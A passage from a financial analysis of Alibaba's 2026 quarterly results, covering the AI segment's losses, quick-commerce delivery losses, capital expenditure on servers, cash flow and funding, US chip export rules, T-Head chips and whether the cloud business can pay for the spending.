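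| Item | September quarter 2025 | September quarter 2026 | Effect on profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| E-commerce | about 11,330 | 38,851 | about +27,520 |
| Cloud segment | about 4,000 | 8,838 | about +4,840 |
| AI segment | −3,435 | −10,503 | −7,068 |
| All others, unallocated costs and eliminations | about −2,820 | about −4,550 | about −1,730 |
| Items left out of adjusted EBITA | −3,708 | −3,520 | +188 |
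| Income from operations | 5,365 | 29,116 | +23,751 |

The AI segment reduced group profit by about RMB7.1 billion, but the improvement in e-commerce was almost four times as large. 信報 attributes that improvement mainly to smaller losses in quick commerce, Alibaba's fast-delivery business.

Alibaba had expanded this business at the end of April 2025 with Taobao Instant Commerce, and spent heavily in a price war over food delivery. 王 estimates the loss in the September quarter of 2025 at RMB35 billion in one passage and RMB30 billion in another, and the loss a year later at around RMB10 billion. By these estimates, smaller delivery losses improved profit by RMB20 billion to RMB25 billion, about three times the increase in the AI loss.

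Alibaba's accounts from the time support estimates of this size. Its *Announcement of the September Quarter 2025 Results and Interim Results* shows that profit at the Chinese e-commerce business fell by RMB33.8 billion from a year earlier. The company listed quick commerce first among the causes, ahead of user experiences and technology.

The price war also helps explain why the June and September headlines of 2026 pointed in opposite directions, because Alibaba was comparing its June result with a fairly good quarter a year earlier and its September result with a very bad one. In the June quarter of 2025, Taobao Instant Commerce had been running for only about two months, and the group still earned almost RMB35 billion from operations. The price war was most intense during the September quarter of 2025, when operating profit fell to RMB5,365 million.

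Comparing with 2024 removes most of this effect. Operating profit was RMB35,246 million in the September quarter of 2024, so the 2026 figure was 17% lower than in 2024, even though it was 443% higher than in 2025.

Delivery losses could continue to reduce the group's profit. 王 reports that Jiang Fan, who runs Alibaba's Chinese e-commerce business, said on the November call that the company still aimed to halve them next year and make quick commerce profitable in fiscal year 2029. Halving a loss of RMB10 billion a quarter would raise quarterly group profit by RMB5 billion, about as much as halving the AI segment's September-quarter loss.

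### What operating profit reveals about AI spending

Operating profit also nearly doubled between the June and September quarters of 2026, rising by RMB13,955 million. Of that increase, RMB8,648 million, or 62%, came from the items that adjusted EBITA leaves out, which were much smaller without another large write-down or fine. The smaller AI loss contributed RMB3,358 million, or 24%, so the rise in operating profit is weak evidence that Alibaba had brought its AI spending under control.

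Operating profit better shows whether the rest of Alibaba earns enough to cover the AI segment's losses. Without the segment, Alibaba would have made an operating profit of RMB29,022 million in the June quarter and RMB39,619 million in the September quarter. The AI loss used up 48% of the first amount and 27% of the second. The group therefore remained profitable after paying for the labs and the Qwen app, but this does not mean it had enough cash for new data centers.

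The AI loss as a share of what the group would have earned without it is a poor guide to changes in AI spending. In the September quarter of 2025, the AI segment lost RMB3,435 million, and the share was 39% because delivery losses had left so little profit. The share was lower in the September quarter of 2026, when the AI loss was three times as large.

Operating profit also reflects purchases of AI equipment only gradually, through depreciation, so a company can greatly increase this spending without an immediate fall in profit. KrASIA reports that capital expenditure at Tencent, one of Alibaba's main rivals in AI, rose by about 176% in the June quarter of 2026, while its adjusted operating profit grew by 9.2%.

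Alibaba's next results will again be hard to interpret because operating profit in the December quarter of 2025 was only RMB10,645 million. If Alibaba just matches its September-quarter profit, it will report a year-on-year increase of about 174%. If the AI segment lost RMB18 billion more than in the September quarter and everything else stayed the same, group operating profit would still not fall from a year earlier.

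## How the spending is paid for and what limits it

Alibaba's other businesses earned enough in the June and September quarters of 2026 to cover the AI segment's loss, but the group still spent far more cash than it took in, mainly because of its capital expenditure on servers, data centers and other long-lived equipment. Capital expenditure was RMB67.7 billion in the June quarter and RMB50.5 billion in the September quarter, nearly five times the AI segment's loss in each quarter.

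The RMB81.5 billion total of the June quarter's loss and capital expenditure isn't the cost of Qwen, because outside cloud customers will use many of the new servers. If the cloud segment passes on depreciation when it charges the labs for computing, the loss also includes part of the cost of older servers.

### The RMB380 billion plan

In February 2025, Alibaba said it would invest more than RMB380 billion in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. 饶 notes that this was more than it had spent on such infrastructure in the previous ten years.

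Alibaba's capital expenditure was RMB38.7 billion in the June quarter of 2025 and about RMB31.5 billion in the September quarter. It spent roughly RMB53 billion over the next two quarters, judging by the gap between operating cash flow and free cash flow in its results for the full fiscal year. Spending was much higher in the two quarters after that, which bring the six-quarter total to between RMB240 billion and RMB245 billion, or about 64% of the plan.

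If the three years began in April 2025, Alibaba has spent 64% of the money in half the time. At the September quarter's pace, it would spend the remaining RMB138 billion or so by the middle of 2027. The 64% figure slightly overstates its progress, because the group's capital expenditure also includes some equipment for other businesses. If 90% of that expenditure went to AI and cloud infrastructure, Alibaba has spent about 57% of the planned amount.

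Management had already suggested in November 2025 that RMB380 billion might be too little, according to MarketBeat's (2025) summary of that month's earnings call. Alibaba said then that it had spent about RMB120 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure over the previous four quarters. It spent almost as much in the June and September quarters of 2026 alone.

Alibaba gave three reasons for the 75% jump in spending in the June quarter. The first was the timing of purchases, since a few large orders can shift a lot of spending from one quarter to another. The 25% fall in the next quarter fits this explanation.

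The second was a need for more CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. A language model does most of its calculations on specialized AI chips, but an agent also runs programs, opens web pages and searches databases, and much of that work needs CPUs. The growth of agents therefore increases spending on both kinds of processor.

Alibaba also paid higher prices for many chip components, so its spending grew faster than its computing capacity. If prices had risen by 20%, for example, 75% more spending would have bought only 46% more equipment. Alibaba did not say how much prices rose.

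### How servers become costs

The June quarter's RMB67.7 billion of equipment adds about RMB3.4 billion of depreciation a quarter if spread over five years, RMB4.2 billion over four years, or RMB2.8 billion over six. Five years is an assumption, and buildings usually last much longer than servers.

Depreciation normally starts when equipment is ready for use, and some of what Alibaba paid for in the June quarter probably wasn't ready by the end of it. The value of the group's property and equipment rose by RMB29.8 billion during the quarter, whereas capital expenditure minus depreciation would have raised it by about RMB56 billion. Most of the RMB26 billion difference may have been advance payments to suppliers, because long-term prepayments and similar assets rose by RMB24.4 billion. The balance sheet doesn't show how much of that was for servers.

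Earlier purchases are reducing profit, since quarterly depreciation and related costs rose from RMB6.9 billion to RMB11.8 billion in a year. Once the equipment bought in the June and September quarters of 2026 is running, it will add about RMB5.9 billion a quarter to depreciation, assuming a five-year life. That equals two thirds of the cloud segment's profit in the September quarter, so that equipment will have to bring in a lot of revenue just to keep the segment's profit from falling.

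If capital expenditure stayed at RMB59 billion a quarter, the average of those two quarters, quarterly depreciation would approach that amount in about five years, as new servers replaced older and cheaper ones. The group's adjusted EBITA in the June quarter was less than half that amount, even though depreciation was still only RMB11.8 billion.

Alibaba does not publish depreciation by segment. The cloud segment probably bears most of it and passes it on to the AI segment through the internal price of computing, so higher depreciation could increase the AI segment's loss even if the labs used no more computing than before.

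### Where the cash went

Alibaba's free cash flow went from an inflow of RMB73.9 billion in fiscal year 2025 to an outflow of RMB46.6 billion in fiscal year 2026. AI was only part of the reason. Operating cash flow fell by RMB87.3 billion, and Alibaba cited investment in quick commerce, as well as in cloud infrastructure, as a cause.

The table shows the group's free cash flow and liquid funds in billions of renminbi. Liquid funds are its cash, short-term investments and other deposits and debt securities that it can use freely.

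| Quarter | Free cash flow | Liquid funds at the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| September 2025 | −21.8 | 573.9 |
| December 2025 | +11.3 | 560.2 |
| March 2026 | about −17.3 | 520.8 |
| June 2026 | −44.7 | 474.5 |
| September 2026 | −34.5 | about 510 (estimate) |

The December figures come from Alibaba (2026). The March cash flow is the full-year outflow minus the other three quarters. The estimate for September 2026 is the June balance minus the free cash outflow, plus the proceeds of a share sale in August. It excludes dividends, share buybacks, and changes in debt and exchange rates.

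Alibaba's liquid funds fell by RMB46.3 billion in the June quarter of 2026, almost all of it because of the free cash outflow. A weaker US dollar also reduced the value of its foreign holdings by RMB5.9 billion. Net bank borrowing of RMB11.0 billion partly offset these reductions.

The AI segment's loss contributed less to the outflow than capital expenditure did. If the segment had broken even, the outflow would still have been at least RMB30.8 billion in the June quarter and RMB24.0 billion in the September quarter. It would probably have been higher, because the loss includes depreciation that used no cash in those quarters.

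A large accounting profit does not necessarily provide cash for servers either. In the September quarter, net income attributable to ordinary shareholders was RMB64.5 billion, three times as much as a year earlier, 饶 reports. But Alibaba recorded RMB73.3 billion of interest and investment income, mainly because its stakes in other companies had risen in value. It would have to sell those stakes to turn the gains into cash.

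陈 reports that operations brought in only RMB15.7 billion of cash that quarter. That was 55% more than a year earlier but less than in the June quarter, although operating profit had nearly doubled since then.

### Where the money comes from

E-commerce is the largest source of profit, at nearly RMB40 billion in each of the two quarters, before tax and other costs that adjusted EBITA excludes. Cloud customers' advance payments also partly offset Alibaba's infrastructure spending in the September quarter. These payments help Alibaba pay for equipment sooner, but it must then provide the computing without being paid for it again.

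Alibaba can also borrow. Its bank loans, notes and bonds totaled RMB266.5 billion at the end of June, RMB208 billion less than its liquid funds. Three months earlier, the difference was RMB261 billion. About RMB64 billion of the debt is in convertible and exchangeable bonds, which holders may be able to turn into shares instead of receiving cash.

Alibaba's interest expense was RMB2.4 billion in the June quarter, an annual rate of about 3.5% of its debt. At that rate, another RMB100 billion of debt would add less than RMB0.9 billion to quarterly costs, far less than the AI segment's loss. Alibaba could therefore pay the interest on much more debt, although it would eventually have to repay or refinance it.

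In August 2026, Alibaba raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares. It said that all the money would go into AI, mainly infrastructure, according to 饶. At the exchange rate in Alibaba's June-quarter results, HK$80 billion is about RMB69.5 billion (US$10.2 billion), equal to 88% of the free cash outflow in the June and September quarters combined. New shares require no interest or repayment, but they leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. In the June quarter, Alibaba was still buying back its own shares, spending US$162 million.

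Alibaba can also raise money from businesses it owns. The sale of Lingxi Games, part of the All others segment, would bring in cash once, but Alibaba would give up the company's future profits. The June-quarter results still listed Lingxi among the group's businesses, so the liquid funds at the end of June probably did not include proceeds from the sale.

A stock market listing of the chip designer T-Head could matter more for AI. Caixin (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported the planned listing on 11 November and put T-Head's annual revenue at around RMB10 billion. T-Head could sell new shares and use the money to secure more chip production. If Alibaba kept control, it would still include T-Head's full revenue and costs in its accounts, but part of the profit would belong to the new shareholders.

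The listing could also reveal more about the AI segment's costs. A company going public normally has to describe its dealings with a controlling shareholder, so T-Head might have to disclose what Alibaba Cloud pays for its chips. That disclosure would not show what Alibaba Cloud charges the Qwen labs.

### How long the money could last

饶 reports that Eddie Wu expects Alibaba to invest most heavily in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and then return to positive cash flow in the second half of 2028. Alibaba would therefore need to fund about seven more quarters of negative cash flow, from October 2026 to June 2028.

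The table starts with the estimated RMB510 billion of liquid funds at the end of September 2026. It assumes no new debt, share sales, asset sales, dividends or buybacks. The third column shows when liquid funds would fall to the level of the June 2026 debt, a more cautious limit than running out completely.

| Free cash outflow per quarter | Quarters until funds run out | Quarters until funds only equal debt | Funds left in mid-2028 |
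|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RMB34.5 billion, as in the September quarter | 14.8 | 7.0 | RMB268 billion |
| RMB39.6 billion, the average of the last two quarters | 12.9 | 6.1 | RMB232 billion |
| RMB60 billion | 8.5 | 4.1 | RMB90 billion |

At the recent average, the money would last more than three years. Even at RMB60 billion a quarter, it would last until late 2028. Alibaba is unlikely to run out of cash before the date Wu gave, but its debt could equal its liquid funds in as little as a year.

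The higher outflow is a realistic possibility because Wu expects investment to peak after 2026. Alibaba also needs cash for its ordinary business, so it would probably borrow or raise more money well before its funds ran out. At the end of June, about RMB177 billion of its liquid funds was in deposits and securities with original terms of more than a year, which may be harder to use at short notice.

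Toby Xu said in November that Alibaba wanted free cash flow to turn positive as soon as possible. The company could achieve this fairly quickly by buying fewer servers. If operating cash flow stayed at the September quarter's level, capital expenditure would have to fall by about 70%, to less than RMB16 billion a quarter.

### US rules on chips

Alibaba may be unable to buy the chips it wants even if it has enough money. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still use NVIDIA's chips by renting computing power in data centers outside China.

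A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also limits this. It requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The US government can approve applications, but a company cannot plan a data center around a license it may not get.

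Under the rule, Alibaba's model labs may lose access to foreign computing that they could have used for training, and Alibaba Cloud may find it harder to equip its data centers abroad. In its annual report, Alibaba had described plans to build a global AI infrastructure network for foreign customers and for Chinese companies expanding overseas. Two days before the rule took effect, Caixin reported that Alibaba Cloud planned to build data centers around the world over the following year, with an emphasis on Hong Kong.

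Alibaba reported its September-quarter results on the day the rule took effect. On the earnings call, Wu said the latest export controls on computing equipment would affect the company's products and services in 2027, and lowered expectations for cloud growth that year. Wu did not say how much of Alibaba's computing came from chips the rule covers.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to NVIDIA chips overseas, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Alibaba should be less exposed because it designs its own chips. But it has been releasing a new Qwen flagship every few months, so a similar delay would be a large change.

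### T-Head's chips as a replacement

Alibaba's long-term plan relies on T-Head's chips. 东方财富网's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：AI算力全球依然供不应求 国内近两年尤其紧缺* (2026) reports that Wu expects chips from T-Head's Chinese supply chain to provide a growing share of Alibaba's computing. Caixin writes that these chips should supply most of the new AI computing after 2027, and that Alibaba will invest heavily to expand production.

T-Head's current AI chip is the Zhenwu M890. By August, its Zhenwu chips had more than 650 outside customers. At Alibaba's cloud conference in September, Wu said the company had also begun to install large numbers of M890 "supernodes", which connect many chips closely enough to work on one large model. 澎湃新闻's report of his remarks, *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型，2032年阿里云数据中心规模将超20GW* (2026), adds that the M890's successor, the V900, can work in clusters of up to 500,000 chips. The V900 and a supernode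 that uses it are due in early 2027.

In the earlier training example, a run took 10,000 chips about ten weeks. In theory, a cluster of 500,000 chips of the same speed could finish it in less than a day and a half. Real clusters lose some of this speed because the chips spend time exchanging results and waiting when parts fail. The design allows for 500,000 chips, but Alibaba has not built a cluster of that size.

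Running finished models is usually easier for a new chip than training them, because separate groups of chips can serve different users. Training a flagship model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, with software that can recover when some of them fail. Wu's statement in November that Qwen was already training its next models on T-Head chips is therefore more significant than the chips' use in running the Qwen app. Wu did not say whether these were the largest models or what share of the training used T-Head chips.

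Chip supply may be a bigger problem than chip design. T-Head designs chips but relies on other companies to manufacture them, and US export controls restrict the machines that Chinese factories need to make the most advanced chips. Wu said progress with Chinese chips had exceeded management's expectations, but warned of uncertainty in the supply chain. If production grows more slowly than planned, Alibaba will have to divide a limited number of chips among its labs, the Qwen app and paying cloud customers.

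### Why Alibaba may cut its 20-gigawatt goal

At the September conference, Wu set a goal for Alibaba Cloud to operate more than 20 gigawatts of data centers worldwide by 2032. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and companies often describe the size of AI data centers by how much electricity they can use. This avoids comparing different kinds of chip, but it doesn't show how much computing a center can do, because newer chips do more work with the same power.

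钛媒体's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”* puts Alibaba Cloud's current capacity at about 4 to 6 gigawatts, based on estimates from Goldman Sachs and others. Reaching 20 gigawatts would require adding 14 to 16 in a little over six years. According to the same article, Microsoft's goal for 2032 is 38 gigawatts.

At an illustrative cost of US$20 billion per gigawatt, including chips, 15 more gigawatts would cost about RMB2 trillion, more than five times the RMB380 billion plan. That would average RMB81 billion a quarter until the end of 2032, well above the RMB50.5 billion that Alibaba spent in the September quarter. Alibaba might not have to pay for all of it, because the goal covers data centers that Alibaba Cloud operates, and Wu said the company would expand its infrastructure with partners, who could own some of the buildings or equipment.

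Less than two months later, Wu said that Alibaba might lower the goal because computing policies had changed greatly around the world. 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports that capital expenditure could also fall to some extent, although Alibaba would invest more actively in Chinese chips and their supply chain. This is consistent with Wu's forecast that 2027 and early 2028 will bring the heaviest spending, because Alibaba could spend less than it had planned and still more than it did in 2026.

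Buying less computing capacity would reduce Alibaba's cash outflow, but each unit could cost more. Suppose Alibaba planned to buy 100 units for RMB1 billion each. If it can get only 70, and each costs RMB1.2 billion because replacement chips are slower or components are scarce, its spending falls by 16% while the cost per unit rises by 20%. Slower chips also tend to need more electricity and networking equipment for the same work.

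The AI segment would bear part of that increase if the cloud segment passed it on. If computing made up half of the AI segment's September-quarter costs, a 20% rise in its price would add RMB1.5 billion to the segment's quarterly loss. A shortage could also reduce the loss by leaving the labs with fewer chips, but the savings would come from training fewer models or limiting the Qwen app.

T-Head's chips could eventually lower the unit cost, because Alibaba doesn't pay NVIDIA's profit margin on chips it designs itself. The savings depend on volume, since designing a chip costs largely the same whether T-Head sells ten thousand or a million. The unit cost is therefore more likely to rise in 2027, while T-Head is still increasing production, than after it can supply chips in large numbers.

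## Whether the spending can pay off

Alibaba's AI spending could pay off even if the Qwen app never makes a profit, because management expects most of the return to come from selling computing power. Under its plan, by 2030 cloud profit would far exceed the AI segment's current loss. That depends on how long servers keep earning money, how many chips Alibaba can get and how fast the labs' own costs grow.

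Executives set out most of the plan on the August earnings call and changed part of it in November.

| Target or claim | Before the November call | On the November call |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recover the cost of AI computing | 3 years, later 2.5 or even 2 | |
| Cloud revenue growth in the next fiscal year | 50% | 30% to 45% |
| Yearly external cloud revenue by 2030 | Over US$100 billion | Unchanged |
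| Long-term cloud profit margin | 20% | Unchanged |
| Annual recurring revenue from model-as-a-service (MaaS), end of 2026 | RMB30 billion | |
| Group free cash flow turns positive | | Second half of 2028 |

The August claims come from Statementdog's transcript, and 王 reports the cut in growth guidance from 50%.

### Profit wherever value settles

An AI business needs chips, data centers, models and applications. On the August call, JPMorgan analyst Alex Yao asked which of these would earn the most in the long run. An executive said the answer was very uncertain, but that Alibaba was investing in all of them and could profit whichever proved most valuable.

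Because Alibaba owns its chips, data centers, models and apps, it also has to pay for whichever of them earn little. If most of the profit stays in chips and data centers, its heavy spending on models and apps will bring a small return. Alibaba already sells access to competitors' models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, without paying to develop them.

Management argues that Qwen makes the cloud business more profitable. On the August call, an executive said that having a leading model gave Alibaba "strong pricing power for our compute resources". In November, Eddie Wu said that products combining a model with a particular use could offer customers something unique, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026).

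Qwen may well help, but the cloud segment's rising margin is weak evidence that it does, because computing is so scarce that Alibaba could probably charge more even without its own models. It would be better evidence if customers still paid extra after the shortage ended, but the executive did not expect it to end before 2030.

The Qwen app has a supporting role in this plan. The executive said people wondering what the "super app" for AI would be should look at cloud computing, because all AI products need it.

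### Recovering the cost of servers in three years

The executive said Alibaba could recover its AI capital expenditure in about three years at its current average gross margin. Toby Xu said the company could also recover the cost of servers in about three years, and that they should then produce at least two more years of positive cash flow because their useful life is five years.

Suppose a server costs RMB300 and brings in RMB100 a year after electricity and other running costs. Alibaba would recover the price after three years and have an extra RMB200 after five. That RMB200 would still have to cover sales staff, research, interest and tax, most of which gross margin leaves out.

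This calculation applies only to computing that customers pay for. A server that answers free questions in the Qwen app or trains the next model brings in no money directly. If Alibaba used a fifth of its new servers for such work, the rest would need 3.75 years to recover the cost of all of them. If it used two fifths, the rest would need five years, which is their entire useful life.

Idle servers have a similar effect. If customers rented the computing only 75% of the time, recovering the spending would take at least four years. A September commentary published by 钛媒体 argued that AI companies were starting to compete on how fully they use their computing, and that Wu first had to "find work" for the planned 20 gigawatts of data centers.

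Rental prices could also fall as chips age. If the income from the RMB300 server fell by 20% each year, recovering its cost would take just over four years, and the surplus after five years would be RMB36 instead of RMB200. Prices could fall further when the shortage ends. A server bought in 2028 would work until 2033, so it would earn some of its income after the date when the executive thought supply might catch up.

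The executive argued that old chips keep their value, saying that NVIDIA V100 chips bought in 2018 were still running at full capacity. If new servers also last eight years, the return could be much higher than Alibaba's five-year assumption implies. But even at full capacity, an eight-year-old chip may rent for far less than it did when new.

Management expects to shorten the recovery period to 2.5 or even 2 years by selling more model services, using more T-Head chips, building data centers with partners and collecting payments in advance. Cheaper chips would raise the return, while advance payments would only bring it forward. Partners would presumably want a share of the income from data centers they help pay for.

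### How fast the cloud can grow without using up cash

On the August call, the executive also said that if Alibaba recovers its investment in three years, the cloud business can pay for its own expansion and keep cash flow positive as long as growth stays below 33%. If recovery takes 2.5 years, the limit rises to 40%.

If equipment worth RMB300 billion pays for itself in three years, it brings in RMB100 billion a year. That is enough to expand the equipment by 33% a year, but faster growth would require money from elsewhere.

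But the rule leaves out the cost of replacing old servers. If each server returns 1/*P* of its price at the end of every year and lasts *L* years, and purchases grow at a steady rate *g*, income covers purchases when:

1/(1 + *g*) + 1/(1 + *g*)² + … + 1/(1 + *g*)^*L* = *P*

The table gives the fastest growth that the cloud business could fund by itself under different assumptions.

| Recovery time | Servers never need replacing | Servers last 8 years | Servers last 5 years |
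|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 years | 33% | 29% | 20% |
| 2.5 years | 40% | 37% | 29% |
| 2 years | 50% | 48% | 41% |

Assuming the five-year life that Xu gave, if the cloud business recovers its spending in three years, it can fund growth of about 20% a year with its own cash. Alibaba expects growth of 30% to 45% in the next fiscal year, so the cloud business would probably still need cash from e-commerce, borrowing or new shares.

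The forecast for the second half of 2028 is more ambitious. Yicai Global reports that Wu expects cloud growth to exceed 50% again in that period, when cash flow should also turn positive. By the executive's rule, growth above 50% uses up cash unless Alibaba recovers its investment in less than two years.

Both forecasts could still come true. The cash flow forecast applies to the whole company, according to 凤凰网财经, so e-commerce profits and customers' advance payments could cover a shortfall in the cloud business. Wu also expects profit margins in cloud and AI to improve considerably by 2028 as T-Head's chips replace purchased ones.

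Reports of the November call differ on how soon spending will fall. Yicai Global writes that Alibaba is "moving past the period of heaviest investment", while 饶 and 钛媒体 report that this period will last until mid-2028. If it does last that long, cash flow would have to turn positive within months of its end.

### US$100 billion of cloud revenue by 2030

In Statementdog's transcript, the interpreter gives the 2030 goal as RMB100 billion of external cloud revenue and a gross margin of 20%. Both are almost certainly mistakes. At the June quarter's rate, external cloud revenue was already about RMB142 billion a year, and both an analyst on the same call and 饶 describe the goal as US$100 billion. Morningstar's *Alibaba Earnings*, a note on an earlier quarter, gives the goal as RMB690 billion within five years and the 20% as an adjusted EBITA margin.

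External cloud revenue was probably about RMB48 billion in the September quarter of 2026, based on its 64% growth and the earlier estimate of its share of the segment. That is about US$28 billion a year, and it would have to grow by about 37% a year for four years to reach US$100 billion.

The table shows what different growth rates would produce by the September quarter of 2030, in billions of US dollars a year. The first profit column uses the cloud segment's margin in the September quarter of 2026, and the second uses management's target margin.

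| Growth over the four years | External revenue | Profit at 14.5% | Profit at 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% every year | 80 | 11.6 | 16.1 |
| 30%, then 40% for three years | 100 | 14.5 | 20.1 |
| 30% for two years, then 50% for two years | 107 | 15.5 | 21.4 |
| 45%, then 40% for three years | 112 | 16.2 | 22.4 |

Alibaba can have a slow year and still reach the goal, but growth has to recover afterwards. If growth were 30% a year, Alibaba would fall about US$20 billion short.

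Management's short-term forecasts have been accurate. In August, executives predicted that annualized revenue from AI-related products would reach nearly US$10 billion in the September quarter, and it reached about US$10.6 billion. They also predicted faster cloud growth, which rose from 45% to 53%. The new export rules invalidated the forecast for the following year.

东方财富网 reports that the long-term goal depends on T-Head's suppliers. According to Yicai Global, Alibaba will reserve T-Head's best chips first for its own model development and important partners, and will buy more chips from other Chinese companies for inference. Ordinary cloud customers may have to wait for T-Head's best chips or use others.

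A shortage of computing power could help Alibaba reach its margin target but hold back the revenue it is aiming for. The Japanese bank Mizuho expects the export rules to limit Alibaba's cloud growth but thinks scarce computing could support prices and margins, 凤凰网财经 reports. Once supply catches up, Alibaba will need lower costs to keep a 20% margin.

If Alibaba reaches both targets, its cloud business will earn about US$20 billion a year. That is more than three times the AI segment's loss, which was about US$6.2 billion a year at the September quarter's rate. Even with US$80 billion of revenue at the present margin, cloud profit would be almost twice that loss.

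But the AI segment's loss may not stay at US$6.2 billion. If it grew as fast as external cloud revenue, it would reach about US$22 billion and use up the entire profit. Over the past year, the loss grew faster than that revenue. The loss has fallen in recent quarters, however, and the plan works much better if that continues.

Alibaba could cover the loss and still earn a poor return on its investment. If capital expenditure stayed at the average of the last two quarters for four years, it would total about US$139 billion. If annual cloud profit were US$20 billion and the AI loss didn't change, the remaining annual profit would be about 10% of that spending, before tax. Some of the profit would come from older cloud services that Alibaba could have sold without most of the new spending.

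### What the AI segment would need to break even

The AI segment had costs of RMB14.9 billion and revenue of RMB4.4 billion in the September quarter. If its costs stayed the same, it would need 3.4 times as much revenue to break even. At the 51% growth rate it reported that quarter, this would take about three years.

New customers also increase costs, so the next table assumes that each additional yuan of revenue adds some cost, while the segment's existing costs stay the same.

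| Additional cost per yuan of new revenue | Quarterly revenue needed | Multiple of September-quarter revenue | Time at 51% growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | RMB14.9 billion | 3.4 | 2.9 years |
| RMB0.25 | RMB18.4 billion | 4.2 | 3.5 years |
| RMB0.50 | RMB25.4 billion | 5.7 | 4.2 years |
| RMB0.75 | RMB46.4 billion | 10.5 | 5.7 years |

Cutting costs would help more quickly. If Alibaba reduced the segment's costs by a third, it would need 2.2 times the present revenue to break even. But a larger Qwen model or another free milk tea promotion could easily raise costs instead.

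Subscriptions alone are unlikely to close the gap. At a hypothetical price of RMB20 a month, the Qwen app would need 175 million new subscribers to earn another RMB10.5 billion a quarter, even if serving them cost nothing. That is more than all the monthly users QuestMobile counted for the app in the first half of 2026. QwenWork would need 35 million paid seats at RMB100 a month to earn the same amount. Businesses usually pay more per user than consumers do, so QwenWork seems more promising.

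MaaS revenue could help the group, although it very probably belongs to the cloud segment. Annual recurring revenue from MaaS, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed RMB16 billion by August. An executive said on the call that Alibaba still expected this to reach RMB30 billion by the end of 2026. That requires growth of 88% in a little over four months, or about 15% a month.

Even RMB30 billion a year in MaaS revenue would be too little to pay for the labs and apps. At the September quarter's rate, the AI segment was losing RMB42 billion a year. MaaS would cover 71% of that loss if running the models cost nothing, and 29% at an illustrative gross margin of 40%.

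The cloud segment as a whole is much closer to covering the loss. Its profit was RMB8.8 billion in the September quarter and would have to rise 19% to match the AI loss, if that loss stays the same. At the same margin, that would take about RMB72 billion of quarterly revenue. The segment's revenue grew 26% between the June and September quarters, so Alibaba could reach that level soon if it can get enough chips.

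### How investors and analysts reacted

Alibaba's New York shares opened 4.2% lower on 20 August, after the company reported the US$2 billion loss. They fell by as much as 5.4% before closing 1.3% higher at US$130.53, KrASIA reports. In Hong Kong the next day, the shares opened 2.4% higher but later fell as much as 1.7% below their previous close.

The pattern reversed on 19 November. 王 writes that the New York shares rose more than 3% before the market opened, then lost those gains after Wu lowered the growth guidance. They closed 1.3% lower at US$83.31, about 43% below their price at the start of the year.

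The timing suggests the lower guidance mattered, but other technology shares were falling too. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed in New York, lost 2.25% that day, so Alibaba's shares did better than the index. The next morning in Hong Kong, they rose 2.4% while the main technology index fell almost 4%, according to 凤凰网财经.

Investors also had to consider a profit shortfall and the dilution of existing shareholders by Alibaba's share sale in August. 陈 (2026), in *阿里巴巴：第二季度营收2715.2亿元*, reports that adjusted net income was RMB19.9 billion, against a forecast of RMB26.6 billion, although revenue was slightly higher than expected.

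The second closing price was 36% lower than the first, even though the AI loss had narrowed and cloud growth had accelerated. The share price is a poor measure of whether Qwen is a good investment because it also reflects e-commerce, the value of Alibaba's investments, export rules and overall market sentiment. The most important evidence won't be available until 2028 or later.

Analysts disagreed more about the value of Alibaba's shares than about its strategy. Alicia Yap and colleagues at Citigroup cut their price target for the New York shares to US$160, citing lower valuations across the industry. They called the new growth guidance a pragmatic response to export limits and thought Alibaba's own chips left it relatively well placed, 中财网 reports. Mizuho raised its target from US$200 to US$205 on the day of the results, describing the problem as a delay that did not change its case for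 investing.

Citigroup's target was 92% above the closing price, and Mizuho's was almost 2.5 times that price. Morningstar had earlier valued the shares at US$258. These gaps mean either that investors were too pessimistic or that analysts relied too heavily on profits many years away.

### How the loss compares with other developers

Tencent is the closest large Chinese comparison, although it earns most of its money from games, advertising and financial services. KrASIA compared the two groups' June-quarter results, shown in the table in billions of renminbi. Tencent's revenue is an estimate based on its capital expenditure and the percentage of revenue that this represented.

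| June quarter 2026 | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 269.0 | about 205 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 27.3 | 75.6 |
| Capital expenditure | 67.7 | 52.8 |
| Capital expenditure as a share of revenue | 25.2% | 25.8% |
| Free cash flow | −44.7 | −13.8 |

Alibaba and Tencent invested a similar share of their revenue, but Tencent earned almost three times as much profit. An additional loss as large as that of Alibaba's AI segment would reduce Tencent's adjusted operating profit by only 18%. Tencent's capital expenditure rose to RMB65.1 billion in the September quarter, according to 王, more than Alibaba's RMB50.5 billion.

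The companies define adjusted profit and free cash flow differently, so the comparison is approximate. It also uses group-wide figures, so it cannot show whether Tencent's AI models and apps lost more or less than Alibaba's.

Alibaba's cloud segment revenue grew by 45% to RMB48.4 billion in the June quarter, while AI cloud infrastructure revenue at Baidu, the Chinese search company, grew by 50% to RMB7.3 billion. Alibaba's figure is larger partly because it includes a wider range of services and T-Head. The similar growth rates suggest that demand was strong across the market, and that Alibaba's growth does not necessarily come from better models.

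Specialist developers such as Zhipu and MiniMax in China, and OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, have businesses more like the AI segment. But they record the cost of developing a model and the revenue from selling it in the same accounts, whereas Alibaba very probably splits them between two segments.

The table adds MaaS back so that Alibaba can be compared with them. It uses quarterly revenue of RMB4 billion, based on the August rate, and an assumed gross margin of 30%. Revenue and losses are in billions of renminbi.

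| | Revenue | Loss | Loss per yuan of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June quarter, as reported | 3.3 | 13.9 | 4.2 |
| June quarter, with MaaS | 7.3 | 12.7 | 1.7 |
| September quarter, as reported | 4.4 | 10.5 | 2.4 |
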